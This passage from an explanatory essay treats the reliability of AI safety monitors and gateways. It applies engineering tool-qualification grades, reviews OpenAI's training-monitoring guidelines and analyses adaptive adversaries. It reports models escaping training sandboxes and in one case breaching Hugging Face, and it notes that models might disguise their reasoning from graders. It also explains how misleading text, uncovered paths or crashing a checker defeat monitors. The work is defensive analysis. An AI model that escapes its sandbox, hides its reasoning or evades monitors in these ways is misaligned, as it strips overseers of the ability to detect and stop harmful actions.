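Suppose the company's engine has a β of 1%, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the second checker has any fault. The combined β is then at most 0.01%. Demonstrating that rate by testing the pair would take 30,000 clean tests, while demonstrating the engine's 1% takes only 300. The rest of the assurance comes from the argument that the second checker has no faults.

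A database permission is a good candidate. The company could move its exports to a separate store and give the agent's account no right to delete anything from the customer store. This protection wouldn't depend on the catalogue or on how the request is interpreted.

Justifying *p* is difficult. A proof can support a low value, but engineers must also allow for mistakes in the specification, the proof's assumptions and the installation. Some mistakes, such as leaving a kind of customer record out of the specification, would defeat both checkers. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a separate probability, *C*, for a shared mistake like this. In the worst case, the limit becomes *C* + (1 − *C*) × β × *p*. If *C* is only 0.1%, the limit in the example rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared mistake. An independent review of the specification could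 reduce that risk, while further work on either checker would hardly affect it.

### Graded schemes

Few owners can estimate all these probabilities. Engineers in older industries instead sort their tools into grades, and the grade determines how much evidence a tool needs. The four best-known schemes start from different questions:

| Scheme | Question for the assessor | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330, for tools used to build aircraft software | Could the tool put an error into the software or only fail to detect one, and how serious is a failure of that software? | TQL-5 (least evidence) to TQL-1 |
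| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Could a malfunction of the tool introduce or miss an error, and would something else catch it? | TCL1 to TCL3 (most evidence) |
| IEC 61508, for industrial safety systems | Can the tool's output affect the software that runs? | T1 to T3 for tools used during development |
| Common Criteria, for security products | How thoroughly have independent evaluators examined the product's security claims? | EAL1 to EAL7 (most thorough) |

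The aviation rules generally demand less from a tool that only looks for errors than from one that writes flight software. Even for the most critical software, a checking tool needs at most TQL-4, and only if engineers use its results to justify dropping some other activity. Otherwise it needs the less strict TQL-5. The lower requirement is reasonable when other checks remain, but an AI developer who stops reading a model's answers because a grader passes them has removed one of those checks.

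The rules for cars require less evidence about a tool when its mistakes are likely to be caught later. An assessor first determines whether a malfunction could matter. If it could, the assessor rates the chance of preventing or detecting it as high, medium or low, which gives a tool confidence level (TCL) of TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3 respectively. A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. A team can therefore either gather evidence about the tool or add another check on its output.

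Common Criteria is the only one of the four built around attackers. At higher grades, evaluators examine more of the design and try to defeat the product with more skill and resources. A certificate covers only the claims the developer listed, in the configuration the evaluators examined. A gateway could therefore hold a high grade even if there is an unguarded command-line tool beside it.

None of these schemes was written for AI graders or gateways, but two of them can be applied by analogy to a test suite that sets rewards during training and to the company's gateway:

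| Checker | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite that rewards a model's programs | T3, because its verdicts shape the model that people will run | TCL3 if nobody reviews the accepted programs; perhaps TCL2 if developers audit a sample with stronger tests |
| Gateway that approves deletions | No T class, because it operates at run time and counts as part of the safety system | TCL3 if deletions are permanent; perhaps TCL1 if the database keeps deleted records for a month and staff reconcile the logs every day |

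The grader's class depends on its use. If developers used the same test suite only to calculate a benchmark score, it would be T2, the class for tools that can miss an error but can't create one. In training it is T3, because a false acceptance changes the model. Under IEC 61508, a T3 tool needs evidence that it conforms to its specification, or measures to control its failures, and few training projects document either.

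To count as a safety system, the gateway would have to meet the numerical targets in IEC 61508. For a protection that has to act more than once a year, the lowest grade requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. The company's 15 harms a year is about 175 times that rate. The standard is meant for machinery that can injure people, and nobody would hold a record store to it, but the comparison shows how far an ordinary gateway is from what engineers call a safety system.

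### What AI developers and regulators ask of monitors

AI developers have also begun to borrow safety cases from these industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the housekeeping agent, the main claim might be that fewer than ten harmful actions a year get through, with separate evidence for coverage, availability and β.

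In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has studied.

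The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines ask developers to run a live monitor with high recall (a low β) that can alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run before harm occurs. They also ask developers to store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them, and to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, since a model rewarded for its reasoning could learn to disguise it. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model.

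Coverage was the weak point in OpenAI's July incident. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the escape began during internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's monitors for misbehaviour weren't active. Their β was irrelevant because *c* was zero. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) put monitoring at an estimated 20% on top of the computing it covers.

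OpenAI knows less about β, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company admits it can't yet confidently measure how often it misses misbehaviour on open-ended real traffic. Random sampling in its monitoring system could help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first layer of inexpensive classifiers that pass suspicious activity to an AI reviewer, along with a random 5% of the activity they didn't flag. If the reviewer found four real problems in that 5%, the classifiers would have missed about 80 in all, with a 95% range of roughly 20 to 200. This estimate leaves out problems the reviewer also missed. Activity from OpenAI's frontier training runs goes straight to the reviewer, so the sample can't measure what the reviewer misses in those runs.

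An alarm that comes too late has the same effect as a false acceptance. Under the August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the human review fails closed. When a model reached the internet from a training environment in September, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order.

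These times may be short enough for an attack that takes many hours. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors, they raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this test. The test also used a known case, which the developers had in mind when they improved the system. Even the 15-minute alarm would come too late to prevent an action that takes a fraction of a second, such as deleting a customer record.

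By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It has also begun a pilot in which outside assessors work on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose work includes assessing the company's monitoring systems. Independent assessment matters because a developer who writes the safety case also wants the training run to continue.

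The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but writes that following all of them would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt as an incident even if something prevented it. That would improve the statistics, because prevented attempts are far more common than successful ones and show how often the checkers have to intervene.

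Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the European Union's AI Act sets a maximum β for a monitor, so developers choose their own standard of evidence. California does require large developers to publish how they manage risks from models that evade oversight inside their own companies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both laws, covers some of these risks.

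News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers across the industry to agree on capability thresholds and show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) links this to OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. If that is right, a β measured on one model is too optimistic for the next, and developers have to measure it again for each new model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

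### An adversary who adapts

A serious objection to this arithmetic is that β is an average over some set of violations, and an adversary doesn't choose violations at random. An adversary also looks for a path that bypasses the gateway, so 90% coverage offers little protection, and may be able to crash the checker, which drives availability towards zero in a system that fails open. On this view, the estimate of 15 harms a year applies to an agent that makes honest mistakes and is almost no guide to the harm a hijacked one would do.

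Ray's analysis supports the objection but offers a partial reply. Suppose an owner uses ordinary violations to set a judge's threshold so that the risk over *H* attempts is at most δ. If an adversary then alters the text the judge reads, raising β by at most η on each attempt, the risk can be as high as δ + *H* × η. If the owner knows η and it is smaller than δ / *H*, a stricter threshold restores the original guarantee.

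In practice, the condition is very hard to meet. For a 5% risk over 100 attempts, η has to be below 0.05 percentage points. A single short passage of misleading text raised β by at least 20 points for most of the judges Ray attacked, and a determined adversary could raise it by at least that much. With a judge like that, a stricter threshold can't meet the condition unless it blocks nearly everything.

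A better defence is to replace the judge's opinion with a fact that the adversary can't influence. Misleading text in a request doesn't change a record's category in the catalogue, so η is zero for that attack as long as the agent can't edit the catalogue. The "possibly perfect" checker gives stronger protection still. An adversary may find requests that the first checker always misses, but if the second checker has no faults, it will stop them all, however many times the adversary tries. The chance that any attempt succeeds is then at most *p* plus the probability of a shared mistake. A β above zero doesn't give that protection against unlimited attempts.

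Owners can also measure resistance to attack directly, if they count attackers instead of attempts. A thousand attempts by one team may all fail because the team lacked one idea. If 20 independent teams with a stated budget all fail, then with 95% confidence fewer than 14% of similar teams would succeed. This bound is weaker than the figures usually quoted for β, but it concerns the right risk. OpenAI has groups of its strongest models continually try to break out of its training environments, which is an easy way to get many attempts. Models from one developer probably share many ideas, though, so a group of them counts as fewer independent attackers than it has models.

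The ordinary β, the rate at which a checker misses accidental violations, is still useful because an adversary can usually get past the checker at least that often. A checker that misses 5% of accidental violations isn't good enough against an attacker with 100 attempts, and the owner can reject it without paying for an attack team.

Ray proposes that anyone who publishes a guarantee for such a checker should state which violations they used to set its threshold, why future violations should resemble them, and how large an attack the guarantee allows for. They should also report both error rates at the threshold in use, and whether the agent can see that the checker has blocked it. With that information, the company could use the same engine for two agents and demand different evidence for each. For a housekeeping agent that reads only its own catalogue, the company can reasonably use the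 estimate of 15 harms a year to decide what to improve. For an agent that also reads emails from strangers, the company should assume that somebody will look for the uncovered path, and close it before giving the agent access to the store.
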